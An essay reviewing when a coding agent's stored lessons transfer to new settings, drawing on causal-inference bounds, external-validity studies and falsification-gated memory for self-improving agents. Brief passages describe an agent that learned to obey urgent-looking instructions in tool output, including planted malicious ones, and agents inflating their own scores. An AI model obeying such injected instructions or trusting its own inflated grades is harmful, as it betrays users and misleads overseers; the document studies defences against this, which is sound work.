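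A learner needs no examples from the target if it knows which digits to subtract. If it doesn't, it can build a predictor for every possible choice and order of inputs (at most 98 for three digits) and use target examples to pick the best. Choosing from a fixed list takes far fewer examples than learning the relationship from scratch.

The same approach works when the target requires several known operations in a new sequence. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim gave the learner source data on operations such as the larger of two numbers, the smaller, and the remainder after division. The target task was to find the greatest common divisor, which no single source operation computes. With about 20 worked examples from the target, the learner predicted nearly as well as a version that was given the correct sequence of operations from the start. After 1,000 examples, it was right about 99% of the time,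 compared with about 74% for a learner that used only the target data. In tests on randomly assembled tasks, about 5 examples were enough if they included the intermediate steps, and about 15 if they showed only the final answer.

None of this helped when the target needed multiplication, an operation missing from the source. The learner then did only as well as one that ignored the source. Methods that merged the source and target data did much worse. Predictions also got worse as the researchers added errors to the account of which operations matched, going from nearly the best possible to worse than merging everything.

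According to the theory, the number of examples needed also grows with the length of the recipe, roughly as the cube of the number of steps in the shortest one that works. This favours storing lessons as parts that an agent can recombine, if a short combination is enough. However, the theory assumes that no hidden factor influences two variables at once, and the full search becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. The experiments also used single digits, which are far less messy than a repository.

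With enough data from the target, an agent could ignore the source and would no longer need a range calculated from it. These ranges are therefore most useful before the agent has acted in the target, or when trials there are expensive or dangerous.

### Ruling out an agent's decisions in advance

So far the uncertainty has been about the new context, but an overseer must also predict the agent, which may not behave in B as it did in A. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an overseer can conclude from watching an agent's decisions and their results.

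The bounds rest on two assumptions. The first is that the agent acts on an internal model of the world and chooses whatever the model predicts will turn out best on average. This has some support from a separate theorem, which shows that agents that do well across many changed environments must have learned a causal model. The second is that the agent is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the overseer watched it. The overseer cannot see the model.

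Now suppose somebody fixes a variable Z at the value z, and the agent knows this. The overseer can rule out a decision d* if some alternative d is better under every internal model that fits the observations. When outcomes are simply good or bad and the agent has no other information about the case, their theorem reduces to one condition:

P_d(Z = z and a good outcome) + P_d*(Z = z and a bad outcome) > 1

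The first term is the share of cases under decision d in which Z already had the value z and d succeeded. Fixing Z at z changes nothing in those cases, so d must succeed at least that often. By the same reasoning, the second term is the minimum share of cases in which d* must fail. In all other cases, the agent's model could predict anything. The overseer can rule out d* only if the guaranteed success rate of d is higher than the maximum possible success rate of d*.

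The condition is hard to meet. If the decision does not affect Z, neither term can exceed the share of cases in which Z had the value z, so that share must be above one half before the overseer can rule anything out. The converse of the theorem also holds. When the condition fails for every alternative, there are always two internal models that fit everything the overseer saw, and d* is worse in only one of them. No analysis of the same observations can therefore show whether d* is worse.

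Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the observed population, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure. All of these patients did well on treatment 1, and half did well on treatment 0. The two treatments worked equally well for the other patients. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients after a second drug has fixed their blood pressure at that level.

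The observations don't establish that the AI will choose treatment 1, even though it looks like the obvious choice. In one internal model that fits them, treatment 1 would succeed in 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20%. In another, the figures are 40% and 80%. The advantage of treatment 1 in the AI's model could be anything from −0.4 to +0.8. Because only 40% of the observed patients had that blood pressure, no results could have ruled out either treatment.

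Most of the practical complications widen the range. If the AI's model may be wrong about the observed environment by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the recorded one in at least 90% of the cases recorded as healthy, the lower limit is −0.64. If the overseer knows that some mechanism will change but not how, the advantage can lie anywhere from −1 to +1, and past behaviour does not narrow that range.

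Knowledge of the causal structure narrows the range, such as a reason to believe that no hidden factor links blood pressure with the outcome. Observation in more environments also narrows it, particularly where an experimenter has already fixed some of the variables that will be fixed later. An overseer who expects a shared cache in B would therefore learn more from watching the agent use a shared cache elsewhere than from a longer record of its work in A.

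### The same decision in forty descriptions

These results concern what an overseer could conclude in the worst case. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* instead measures how far descriptions of a model's behaviour carry over in practice. The researchers took seven simple games from experimental economics, such as choosing between gambles or splitting a sum of money, and described each in 40 ways without changing the payoffs.

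For each game, they used some of the descriptions to fit a simple formula that predicts a model's choice from the payoffs. They fitted a second formula to a description they had held back, then compared the two formulas on that description. They paired each formula's predictions with the actual choices and measured the total variation distance between the two sets of pairs, which is the largest difference in average score that any scoring method running from 0 to 1 could find between them. The distance ranges from 0, where the two formulas are interchangeable, to 1, where some scoring method separates them completely.

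The average distance was 0.349. It was only 0.052 for choices between gambles but 0.525 for two games about generosity and trust, so behaviour carried over best when the choice was mainly about numbers and worst when the story brought fairness to mind. Instructing the models to reason step by step reduced the average from 0.373 to 0.326. The distance fell by about 80% in games presented as a table of payoffs but rose by about 21% in one where a player can reject an unfair offer. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored between 0.049 and 0.129 in the three games where the researchers tried it. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

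By an ordinary measure of prediction error, the formulas from other descriptions were only about 1% worse with step-by-step reasoning and 3% worse without it. The average distance of 0.349 does not mean that a model behaved differently 35% of the time. The distance is much larger than the change in error partly because its calculation first sorts the predictions into 20 bins. A shift too small to affect accuracy can still move many predictions into the next bin, and the worst-case measure counts every one.

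The figure an overseer should use depends on what could go wrong. If a slightly different offer leads to a slightly different result, the small prediction error is the better guide. If a safety rule has a sharp threshold, such as a spending limit an agent must never exceed, small shifts near it can matter a lot, and the worst-case figure is a reason to test there directly.

### Acting on a wide range

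Even a wide bound is enough to make a decision if the whole range falls on one side of the point where the decision changes. This happened in B when the logs could lose at most 4% of messages. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the agent or its overseer also needs a policy for handling uncertainty, and reasonable policies can lead to different decisions.

With no limit on the fault in B's logs, clearing the cache changes the chance of a pass by somewhere between −0.10 and +0.80. An overseer who wants the best guaranteed result would tell the agent only to rerun the tests, since clearing the cache might make things worse. An overseer who wants to keep the largest possible mistake small would tell it to clear the cache, because doing so would lower the chance of a pass by at most 0.10, while not doing so could miss a gain of 0.80. The second policy seems more sensible when a rebuild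 takes little time and compute. It would be reckless if clearing the cache deleted files that a whole team needed, a harm that the chance of a pass doesn't measure.

Ranges can also guide what an agent tries first. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) extends the pair's work on bandits. Its method uses limits calculated from source data to discard actions that cannot be the best and to restrict how much the agent explores the others. The guarantee on the agent's losses holds only if those limits are valid in the target. An overlooked difference between the contexts could make them invalid, and the agent might then discard the best action before trying it. The mathematics is also still being worked out, and the paper corrects some of the graphical statements, algorithms and proofs in Park and Lee's 2025 study.

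When the range is wide, the agent therefore has better reason to investigate than to commit. If a wrong guess in B does little harm and is easy to undo, the agent can try the remedy on the next few failures, check what caused each one, and drop the lesson if stale caches are rare. If a wrong guess could destroy other people's work, the agent should inspect those failures before it clears anything.

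## The external-validity view: a result travels with the conditions that made it work

On the external-validity view, an agent may reuse a lesson if it knows which conditions supported the original result and has reason to think the new context supplies them. The view comes from social scientists, who were asking whether results would hold elsewhere long before selection diagrams existed. Typically, they had an experiment from one school or clinic and a reader who wanted to try the same thing somewhere else. Their answers are less exact than Pearl and Bareinboim's formulas, but they give more guidance on how to find the differences that matter, which is what an agent new to a repository most needs.

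### What can change between one study and the next

The psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity in 1957, and Campbell and Stanley (1963) developed the distinction for researchers who study teaching in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. An experiment has internal validity if the treatment made a difference in that experiment. External validity concerns which other people, settings, versions of the treatment and measures of the outcome the effect extends to. Campbell and Stanley thought the question of external validity was "never completely answerable", and warned that strengthening one kind of validity may weaken the other. For example, a test before the lessons begin can make pupils more responsive to the teaching, so the result may not hold for pupils who never took the test. Similarly, whether a remedy works for an agent could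 depend on the other notes in its prompt.

Lee Cronbach, another psychologist, divided every experiment into units, treatments, observations and settings. He separated the cases a researcher had actually studied from the wider domain the research question was about, and also from kinds of cases that nobody had observed. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference*, built on this scheme. Applied to the lesson about the build cache, it looks like this:

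| Part of the experiment | In repository A | A possible difference in B |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Failed test runs, mostly due to stale caches | Failures mostly due to expired passwords |
| Treatment | Deleting compiled files on one machine | Deleting files that a whole team shares |
| Outcome observed | The next run passes | The tests keep passing for a week |
| Setting | A fast network and one version of the build tool | A slow network and a newer version |

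The stored lesson describes the units and the treatment in a few words and leaves out the rest.

Shadish and colleagues separate two problems that this scheme raises. The first, construct validity, is about choosing the right general description of what happened. In a Montreal experiment, nurses gave patients a hospital tour and some facts about surgery before their operations. A researcher might call the treatment "patient education". That label is too broad if only the facts helped, and too narrow if anything that gives patients a sense of control would have helped. An agent faces the same choice when it writes a lesson, because what helped in A might have been clearing the cache, running the tests again or waiting.

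External validity is whether a causal relationship holds when the people, settings, treatments or outcomes vary. Shadish and colleagues imagine someone who reads about the effect of Head Start, a preschool programme, on the reading scores of poor African American children in Memphis in the 1980s, and wants to know whether a partly similar programme would improve the mathematics scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas. This reader is generalising from one city to another, not to a wider population. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) argue in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* that social scientists have neglected both these kinds of validity because they have concentrated on internal validity.

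Random sampling would help, but researchers can rarely draw a random sample of settings or treatments. According to Shadish and colleagues, scientists in practice rely on five informal principles. They judge surface similarity, set aside irrelevant differences, look for differences that limit where the result holds, interpolate or extrapolate from the cases studied, and try to explain how the cause produces the effect. A memory store that retrieves lessons by similarity automates only the first of these.

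### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

In *Evidence alone is not enough*, a guide for policymakers who have evidence from somewhere else, Jeremy Hardie and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012) explain that a randomised trial can show that a policy worked in one place, but that fact alone is not evidence that it will work in another. A policymaker also needs reason to believe that the policy can play the same causal role in the new place, and that its helping factors (or support factors), the other things a cause needs to produce its effect, will be present.

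Their main example is class size. Smaller classes raised reading scores in Tennessee, but the same policy failed in California, which introduced it quickly and on a large scale. California needed so many more teachers that it had to hire less experienced or less well-trained ones, and the extra classrooms took space from other activities that helped children learn. Even if smaller classes caused the improvement in Tennessee, they could do so only with enough good teachers and enough space.

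Hardie and Cartwright call the search for such factors horizontal search. It begins with how the policy worked. Security cameras in a car park might reduce theft by deterring thieves, in which case they should be visible. If they work by helping the police catch thieves in the act, they should be hidden, and police must be nearby. Likewise, if clearing A's cache worked by removing stale files, B needs a cache that goes stale. If it worked because the rebuild gave an overloaded server time to recover, B doesn't need a cache, and the agent could simply wait.

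So an agent should store its best account of why a remedy worked, along with the conditions that the account requires. A record of what was present at the time would include countless irrelevant details and could easily omit a support factor that never varied. If A's network was always fast, the logs would contain no sign that the rebuild depended on it. To find such factors, Hardie and Cartwright recommend a "premortem", which means imagining that the policy has failed and asking how. They admit that this technique has little theoretical standing and works for some people but not others.

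### The nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

The best-known case in this literature began in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, describes the state's programme as one of very few in the world to have reduced malnutrition on a large scale over a long period. He credits good strategies, strong commitment and careful local design, with intensive analysis before the programme began.

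White (2009), in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation*, describes a World Bank project that took the same model to Bangladesh. In each village, a local woman trained as a nutrition worker weighed infants every week, plotted their weight against their age, and enrolled children who were badly underweight or growing too slowly. The project gave these children extra food and their mothers advice, and it offered both to pregnant women. Its designers expected most of the benefit to come from the advice. They blamed malnutrition on ignorance more than poverty, since it occurred even in the richest fifth of households and some people believed that women should eat less during pregnancy.

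The project's monitoring data showed large falls in malnutrition. About halfway through the project, before any evaluation, the Bank decided to expand it into a national programme. The charity Save the Children UK then compared project areas with other areas and found no difference. The Bank's evaluators matched project families with similar families from a national survey. They found no significant effect on nutrition overall, though the most malnourished children did benefit. Nutrition had been improving across the country because of better rice harvests, higher incomes and cheaper rice. *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, the World Bank's evaluation, concluded that the project had played "a small role, if any" in this improvement.

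Hardie and Cartwright attribute the failure in Bangladesh to a difference in who runs the household. They write that the mother decides who gets the food in Tamil Nadu, but in Bangladesh her mother-in-law does, and the project had not taught the mother-in-law about nutrition. They use this to illustrate what they call vertical search, or looking for a more general description of what worked. "Educate and supply the mother" described the success in Tamil Nadu, but "educate and supply whoever runs the household" would have led the project to the right person in Bangladesh.

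White's account supports part of this explanation. One focus group said they might follow the advice once their mothers-in-law had died. But only a minority of women, though a sizeable one, lived with a mother-in-law, and men did the food shopping in rural Bangladesh. Around 90% of eligible women brought their children to be weighed, although women who lived with their mothers-in-law in more conservative areas were less likely to do so.

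The project also failed for reasons unrelated to mothers-in-law. Most nutrition workers could not tell which children to enrol when the evaluators showed them sample growth charts. Some of the food went to other people, and some replaced meals the family would have provided anyway. Many women learned the advice without following it, partly because poorer women could not afford to eat more during pregnancy. White and Masset (2007), in *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition*, also report that the counselling changed what women knew more than what they did. Even for women who followed the advice, gaining weight in pregnancy probably had little effect on their babies' birth weight, because a mother's weight before pregnancy matters most.

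A better description of the recipient would therefore have fixed only one of several problems. It is also unclear how many of the problems came from differences between the two places, since workers in Tamil Nadu might have misread growth charts too. White points out that nobody had evaluated the programme in Tamil Nadu rigorously by modern standards, so the case may be partly a failure to establish that the programme worked there. The evidence from repository A has the same weakness, because the agent there had no comparison either.

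White proposes writing down the whole causal chain and testing each link. For the cache, the chain might be that stale files cause the failure, the agent deletes the right files, the rebuild finishes, and the tests load the new files. If the fix failed in B, an agent with this chain could find the broken link and repair the lesson. The evaluators in Bangladesh could do this too, and they recommended including husbands and mothers-in-law and training the workers better. The Bank expanded the original model anyway. The national programme closed early three years later, and the Bank's final report recommended reforms similar to those its evaluators had already proposed.

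### The extrapolator's circle

If an agent checks every link in the new context, the result from A adds nothing. Once it has verified that stale files cause B's failure and that a rebuild would replace them, it already knows that clearing B's cache will help. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem as the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. An investigator must know enough about the target to justify extrapolating to it, but not so much that extrapolating becomes redundant. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott suggests that many difficulties in research on language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation.

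Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, shows how statistical adjustment can run into the circle. Let X be a reduction in class size, W the quality of the teacher and Y a pupil's test score, and suppose that

Y = c + bX + gWX + v

where c, b and g are fixed numbers and v covers everything else. Reducing class size by one unit then changes the score by b + gW. If teachers in the new place are worse, an economist can put in the lower value of W, much as the causal theorists reweight a trial by age. But this works only if b and g are the same in both places.

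A factor may not work the same way in both places. Khosrowi gives the example of extra tuition, which might make schooling more effective in one place by helping pupils review their work, and less effective in another because classmates stigmatise those who need it. Adjusting for the amount of extra tuition would then make the prediction worse. The surest way to learn g in the new place is to run an experiment there that varies both class size and teacher quality, but that experiment would also measure the effect of class size directly. X might not even affect Y in the new place.

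Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. An investigator first works out the mechanism in the source context, then compares the two contexts only at a late stage through which any effect must pass. Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It caused cancer in laboratory animals, and people exposed to it had high rates of liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers knew the steps by which animals' bodies processed the poison. If exposure produced the same change in humans at a late stage that any effect on cancer had to pass through, then earlier differences between the species had not blocked the process, so researchers would not need to trace all the earlier steps in humans.

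Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, objects that this still demands too much. Biological and social mechanisms are hard to learn even in the source, and scientists often accept that one thing causes another long before they understand the mechanism. He has also questioned whether the aflatoxin research escaped the circle.

Khosrowi objects that the aflatoxin researchers were explaining something that had already happened, whereas policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something new. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one country, and a second country has never distributed any. Nets help only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Records from the second country can't show what people there would do with nets they have never had. Khosrowi suggests testing the nets' insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents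 how they would use the nets, although residents may misjudge or misreport this. Process tracing also supports only the conclusion that a cause has some effect in the target, and doesn't establish the size of that effect.

An agent deciding whether to clear B's cache is also making a prediction, but unlike a health ministry, it can make a fresh copy of the target and run the failing tests there. That is an experiment in the target, so the agent no longer needs a success rate from A. The lesson is still useful for choosing which experiment to run. The circle is a more serious obstacle for actions that an agent can't rehearse, such as sending a message to customers.

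### Reiss's case for starting with the target

Reiss would drop external validity as a separate question. He thinks treating it separately encourages researchers to establish a claim about a convenient system and then look for a way to extend it to the system they care about. He argues that they should start with a hypothesis about that system and ask what evidence would support it.

Part of his case is a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the best direct study of the target gives the right answer, *q* the same probability for a study of the source, and *r* the reliability of the inference from source to target. He argues that extrapolating is worthwhile only if

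rq > p

If a direct study of the target is 70% reliable and the inference from source to target is 85% reliable, the study of the source must be more than 82% reliable (0.70 ÷ 0.85) for the two steps together to be more reliable than the direct study.

The calculation undervalues extrapolation because it treats the two studies as alternatives. An investigator can use both, and a result from elsewhere can make a weak direct study more convincing. Reiss himself uses evidence from other systems in several ways. Laboratory rats and mice exposed to vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, developed a very rare liver cancer, and doctors later found the same cancer in exposed people. Liver cancer in general has many causes, but hardly anything else could explain a link between the chemical and such a rare form. Researchers learned from the animal studies what to look for, and the human evidence then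 ruled out other explanations.

A lesson written on Reiss's model would help an agent form and test a hypothesis about B. Instead of "clear the cache", it might read, "Stale compiled files can cause failures like this; if so, the tests will pass in a fresh copy." It would also list other possible causes to rule out, such as an expired password. The agent would have to investigate each failure, so memory would save less time than intended. Reiss allows the standard of evidence to vary with the stakes, so an agent could investigate less before a quick, reversible action.

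### How far results have travelled in practice

The economist Eva Vivalt has tried to measure how much the results of development programmes vary. In *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation* (2015), she notes that even similar programmes in similar environments can produce different results. She collected study results through AidGrade, a research organisation she founded. Her blog post *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us about ...* introduces the data.

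Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, finds that effects vary a great deal. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she accounted for the size of the study. According to an early draft of the paper, quoted on an online forum, the result following a significant positive one had roughly a 32% chance of also being significant and positive, a 61% chance of being insignificant and a 7% chance of being significant and negative.

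Those odds overstate how often programmes stop working, because a small study can miss a real effect. Vivalt also found that accounting for the studies' characteristics reduced the variation appreciably, which is a reason to record who achieved a result as well as where. A lesson that an agent learned while an expert was correcting its mistakes may be less useful to an agent working alone.

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) tests whether early successes predict later ones, using trials run by Opower, a company that mailed households energy-saving tips and a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, Opower had run 111 randomised trials with 58 American electricity companies, covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average first-year saving at the next 101.

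The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, even though Allcott adjusted for recorded differences between households. The error was large compared with the savings, which news reports had put at around 2%. In a national programme, it would amount to electricity worth $560 million to $920 million at retail prices. An earlier experiment with about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb had found effects three to six times larger than those at the first ten sites.

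Allcott's predictions needed an assumption that he writes as

Dᵢ ⊥ (Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)) | Xᵢ

Here Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) are household *i*'s energy use with and without the mailings, Dᵢ indicates whether the household is in the early sample, and Xᵢ is its recorded characteristics. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The condition requires households in the early sample to respond the same way as other households with the same recorded characteristics.

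This assumption failed because the early sites were not a random selection. Companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Many companies started with households that used a lot of energy and had more to save. Investor-owned companies tended to join later and achieved smaller savings. This kind of bias can arise even when nobody hides bad results. Allcott also found signs that unrecorded differences between sites mattered, so even 111 trials might not give an unbiased prediction for the whole country.

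He gives a more serious example from surgery. Two large trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience and low death rates. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. Death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and for some patients there, drugs might have been the better choice.

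A memory store can have the same bias. Developers may first try an agent on tidy projects with good tests, and an agent that writes lessons only after successes will learn most where conditions are favourable. Ten confirmations from such projects would be weak evidence that a lesson holds in a neglected one. The store should therefore record how each lesson's test cases were chosen and where the lesson failed, as well as how many times it succeeded.

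Yet Allcott's findings also count against giving up on extrapolation. Despite the bias, randomised trials of the energy programme at other sites (Reiss's indirect route) were still more informative than non-experimental estimates from the same site. Likewise, if B's logs cover only the occasions when someone chose to clear the cache, a well-measured result from other repositories could be a better guide than B's own history.

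Results can also become outdated. In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) treats "temporal validity" as a form of external validity and argues that social scientists make large errors when the things they study change quickly. He is particularly concerned with the internet's growing role in politics and society. Software changes quickly too, so an agent should record each lesson's date and the versions of the tools involved. The versions matter more, because a two-year-old lesson may still be sound if nothing it depends on has changed.

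### Does a diagram express this knowledge or presuppose it?

Bareinboim and Pearl dismiss earlier work on external validity as "limited to verbal narratives", meaning informal guidelines that never solved the problem of generalising. Pearl and Bareinboim offer selection diagrams for "expressing knowledge about differences and commonalities between populations". On this view, a support factor is a variable that alters the effect, and a selection node marks any such variable that may differ between the contexts.

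Someone who shares Cartwright's concerns could reply that the difficult work comes before anyone can draw the diagram. The rules of the do-calculus operate on variables that someone has already chosen. California's planners could have drawn an arrow from class size to teacher quality, with a selection node to show that the relationship might differ from Tennessee's. But they would first have had to realise that hiring thousands of teachers would lower the average standard. In Bangladesh, an analyst who used "food given to the mother" as a variable without considering who controlled the food would have left out the mother-in-law.

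However, the causal theorists are right that a list of conditions is not enough. A policymaker who had a complete list of local conditions but didn't know how they were related could still adjust for the wrong one, as with language skill in their Los Angeles example. White's causal chains and Steel's process tracing show some of these relationships, and both are already close to diagrams.

So drawing the diagram does require the knowledge that Hardie and Cartwright tell policymakers to look for, but the diagram makes that knowledge easier to check. For a remedy with one or two support factors, a sentence such as "this needs a cache that goes stale and a network fast enough for a full rebuild" may be enough. A diagram is worth the effort when several conditions interact or the agent needs to estimate the size of an effect. Either way, the agent can still overlook a condition that was present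 every time the remedy worked, and the surest way to discover it is to try the remedy where that condition is missing.

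## The testing view: try a lesson on counterexamples before storing it

On the testing view, a new lesson is a hypothesis, and an agent should store it only after looking for cases where it fails and finding none. Nobody has to know why a remedy worked before testing it, because a well-chosen test can reveal a condition the remedy depends on, even if no one thought to write it down.

A gate is a rule for deciding, from test results, whether to add a new lesson to the memory store. The simplest gate accepts any lesson that raises the agent's score on a set of tasks. If those tasks all resemble the one that prompted the lesson, the score won't reflect any harm the lesson does on other kinds of tasks.

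### Helpful lessons that do harm on look-alike tasks

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in a preliminary study. After each task, an agent wrote a lesson in its own words. The researchers then ran the agent with and without the lesson on four groups of tasks: slight variations of the original task, new tasks that called for the same approach, similar-looking tasks where the lesson should not apply, and tasks the agent had solved before.

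Many lessons that helped on new tasks of the same kind did harm on the look-alike tasks. Broad lessons with no clear conditions did more harm than specific ones, both on the look-alikes and on tasks the agent had already solved. When the agent stored one lesson after another, errors built up, especially if it kept every lesson that had improved its results on the original task. The researchers also added conditions to some harmful lessons to specify when to use them. Some of these narrowed lessons still helped and did less harm.

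*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) reports similar results for agents that proposed new rules for themselves after failures. Of the 383 rules the system rejected after replaying tasks, 211 (55%) had helped with the failure that prompted them but damaged behaviour the system was meant to protect. The system checked at most two protected cases in each round, so it may have let other harmful rules through.

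### Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution

Tang and colleagues' remedy, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), turns each lesson into a hypothesis with four parts. For the lesson about the build cache, they might be:

- **Precondition:** a test run fails, but the same tests pass in a fresh copy of the repository.
- **Behaviour change:** clear the build cache and run the tests again.
- **Expected effect:** the build tool recompiles every file and the tests pass.
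- **Verifier:** the test suite, which scores the result automatically.

The system temporarily adds the lesson to the agent's memory and runs the agent with and without the lesson on three sets of test tasks, called probes. By default, it uses 8 target probes, which meet the precondition but differ from the original task in detail. It also uses 16 falsification probes, chosen to expose a lesson that applies too widely. Some of these lie near the edge of the precondition, and others look like target tasks but need a different response. Finally, it uses 16 regression probes, which the agent can already solve.

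The probes come from earlier tasks, altered versions of the original task and tasks written by a language model. The system discards any that the verifier cannot score reliably. If Δ(x) is the agent's score on probe x with the lesson minus its score without it, on a scale from 0 to 1, the three statistics are:

- gain = the average of Δ(x) over the target probes
- failure rate = the share of falsification probes where Δ(x) < 0 or the expected effect does not occur
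- damage = the average of max(−Δ(x), 0) over the regression probes

Damage counts only losses, so an improvement on one old task cannot make up for breaking another. The system stores the lesson if

gain ≥ 0.03, failure rate ≤ 0.05 and damage ≤ 0.01

One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a single failed falsification probe is enough to keep a lesson out.

A lesson that helps on the target probes but fails other tests can be repaired once. The system looks for a narrower precondition that excludes the failures and keeps most of the successes, then tests the new version on new probes. One agent had learned to edit an existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This lesson gained 10.4 percentage points but failed 3 of 16 falsification probes, because some requests were to add a second event, cancel one or change only a reminder. The narrowed lesson applied only if exactly one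 event matched and the user explicitly asked to change its time. Its gain fell to 7.6 points, but it failed no probes.

Some lessons can't be repaired this way. Another agent had learned to follow instructions in a tool's output if they looked urgent or came with an apparent verification code. The lesson helped on several target probes, but it failed 5 of 16 falsification probes, some of which contained planted malicious instructions. No narrower condition separated the good cases from the bad ones, so the system rejected it.

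Testing continues after a lesson enters the store. Each time the agent uses the lesson, the system checks the score and the expected effect, and updates a running average of violations. When this average exceeds a limit (10% by default), the system stops retrieving the lesson but keeps its record.

### How much the gate helped

The table compares FGSE with weakened versions of itself and with ACE, which revises a playbook of advice after each task without such a gate. The last column gives the share of stored lessons that did harm on tasks the gate had not used.

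| Method | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Harmful stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSE | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| ACE | 11.6% | 3.3% | 7.9% |
| FGSE without falsification probes | 18.6% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| FGSE without regression probes | 8.9% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| FGSE with a language model as judge | 13.8% | 3.9% | 9.4% |

The first two measures favour FGSE partly because its gate selects lessons using the same kinds of test. The harm on held-back tasks and success on the benchmarks are better evidence. With the same model, FGSE completed 78.8% of task goals in AppWorld, compared with 68.2% for ACE. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, FGSE succeeded 39.2% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 36.7% for the best earlier method using that model. These are older models, and the figures may differ for the agents of late 2026.

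Removing the falsification probes lowered the average gain on target tasks only from 12.9% to 11.7% but nearly tripled the share of harmful lessons, so measuring only the gain would hardly have revealed the harm. In one run, the gate stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons and rejected 101 others that passed the test for gain. Those 101 lessons failed 22.8% of their falsification probes on average.

*FINSKILLOPS* (2026) describes a similar gate for agents that answer questions about company filings. A new skill must improve the agent's answers to the targeted questions without making any correct answer in a protected set wrong. The system also checks that the agent does not use the skill on out-of-scope questions.

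### When accepted gains outweigh accepted losses

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, built a gate called Orthogonal Regression Control for an agent that repairs short programs. After each batch of repairs, a language model proposes a new version of a short written skill. The gate runs the agent with the old and new versions on the same tasks and checks the repaired programs in three ways, or channels:

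- public examples, which the agent can see;
- private tests, which are hidden from the agent and from the model that revises the skill;
- metamorphic checks, which test how a program's outputs should relate to each other without needing the right answer. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list should give the same result after the list is shuffled.

For each channel, the gate calculates how much the pass rate changed on each task. A batch may contain only four tasks, too few to trust the average, so the gate uses the bootstrap. It averages the changes in each of the 256 possible draws of four tasks from the batch, allowing repeats, and takes roughly the 5th percentile of those averages as a lower confidence bound. If the new version improves two tasks and leaves two unchanged, one draw in 16 (about 6%) contains only unchanged tasks, so the bound is zero.

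The gate accepts the new skill only if the bound is above zero on the private tests for the current type of task. The bound must also be at least −0.02 in the other two channels, and in all three channels for every earlier batch. The gate also rejects the skill if any program in the private or metamorphic tests is unsafe.

Cheng and colleagues explain what any gate must achieve with an inequality. Let π be the share of proposed lessons that are beneficial, G their average gain and L the average loss from the others. If the gate accepts a share α of the beneficial lessons and a share β of the harmful ones, the agent improves on average when

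παG > (1 − π)βL

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of proposals raise the agent's success rate by 5 points on average, while the rest lower it by 4.

| Gate | Beneficial lessons accepted | Harmful lessons accepted | Average change per proposal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1.50 − 2.80 = −1.30 |
| One test | 60% | 20% | 0.90 − 0.56 = +0.34 |
| Two tests with independent errors | 50% | 4% | 0.75 − 0.11 = +0.64 |
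| Two tests that miss the same harmful lessons | 50% | 20% | 0.75 − 0.56 = +0.19 |

Screening lessons with one imperfect test turns a loss into a gain. Adding a second test nearly doubles that gain if its errors are independent of the first's. If the second test misses the same harmful lessons as the first, it only blocks more good lessons, and the agent would do better with the first test alone.

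### Blind spots and missing verifiers

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, most of the protection against bad changes came from good tests that the agent could not see, and the results show that an extra test can add little. In 479 comparisons, the public examples wrongly approved 209 changes, 197 of them harmful. The private tests and metamorphic checks together wrongly approved only 12, and requiring the public examples to pass as well changed none of the verdicts. In a later experiment, a gate based on the private tests alone made the same decision as the full gate in all 324 rounds.

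Shared blind spots are a particular risk when an agent grades its own work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that store scores with their answers and use them to decide which answers to reuse. An agent that overrates a wrong answer may then keep reusing it. The paper concludes that the correction must come from evidence whose errors differ from the agent's, because a stronger self-evaluator can be more accurate on average and still have the same bias. The result of running a program is often good evidence of this kind.

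Many tasks have no such check. For example, no program can reliably score an apology to a customer the way a test suite can score a repaired program. According to *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026), systems that store code often run it in isolation first, while several that store written procedures have another language model judge them. Others use formal proofs or human reviewers. When Tang and colleagues replaced their verifiers with a language-model judge, the share of harmful stored lessons rose from 3.6% to 9.4%, almost as high as without falsification probes.

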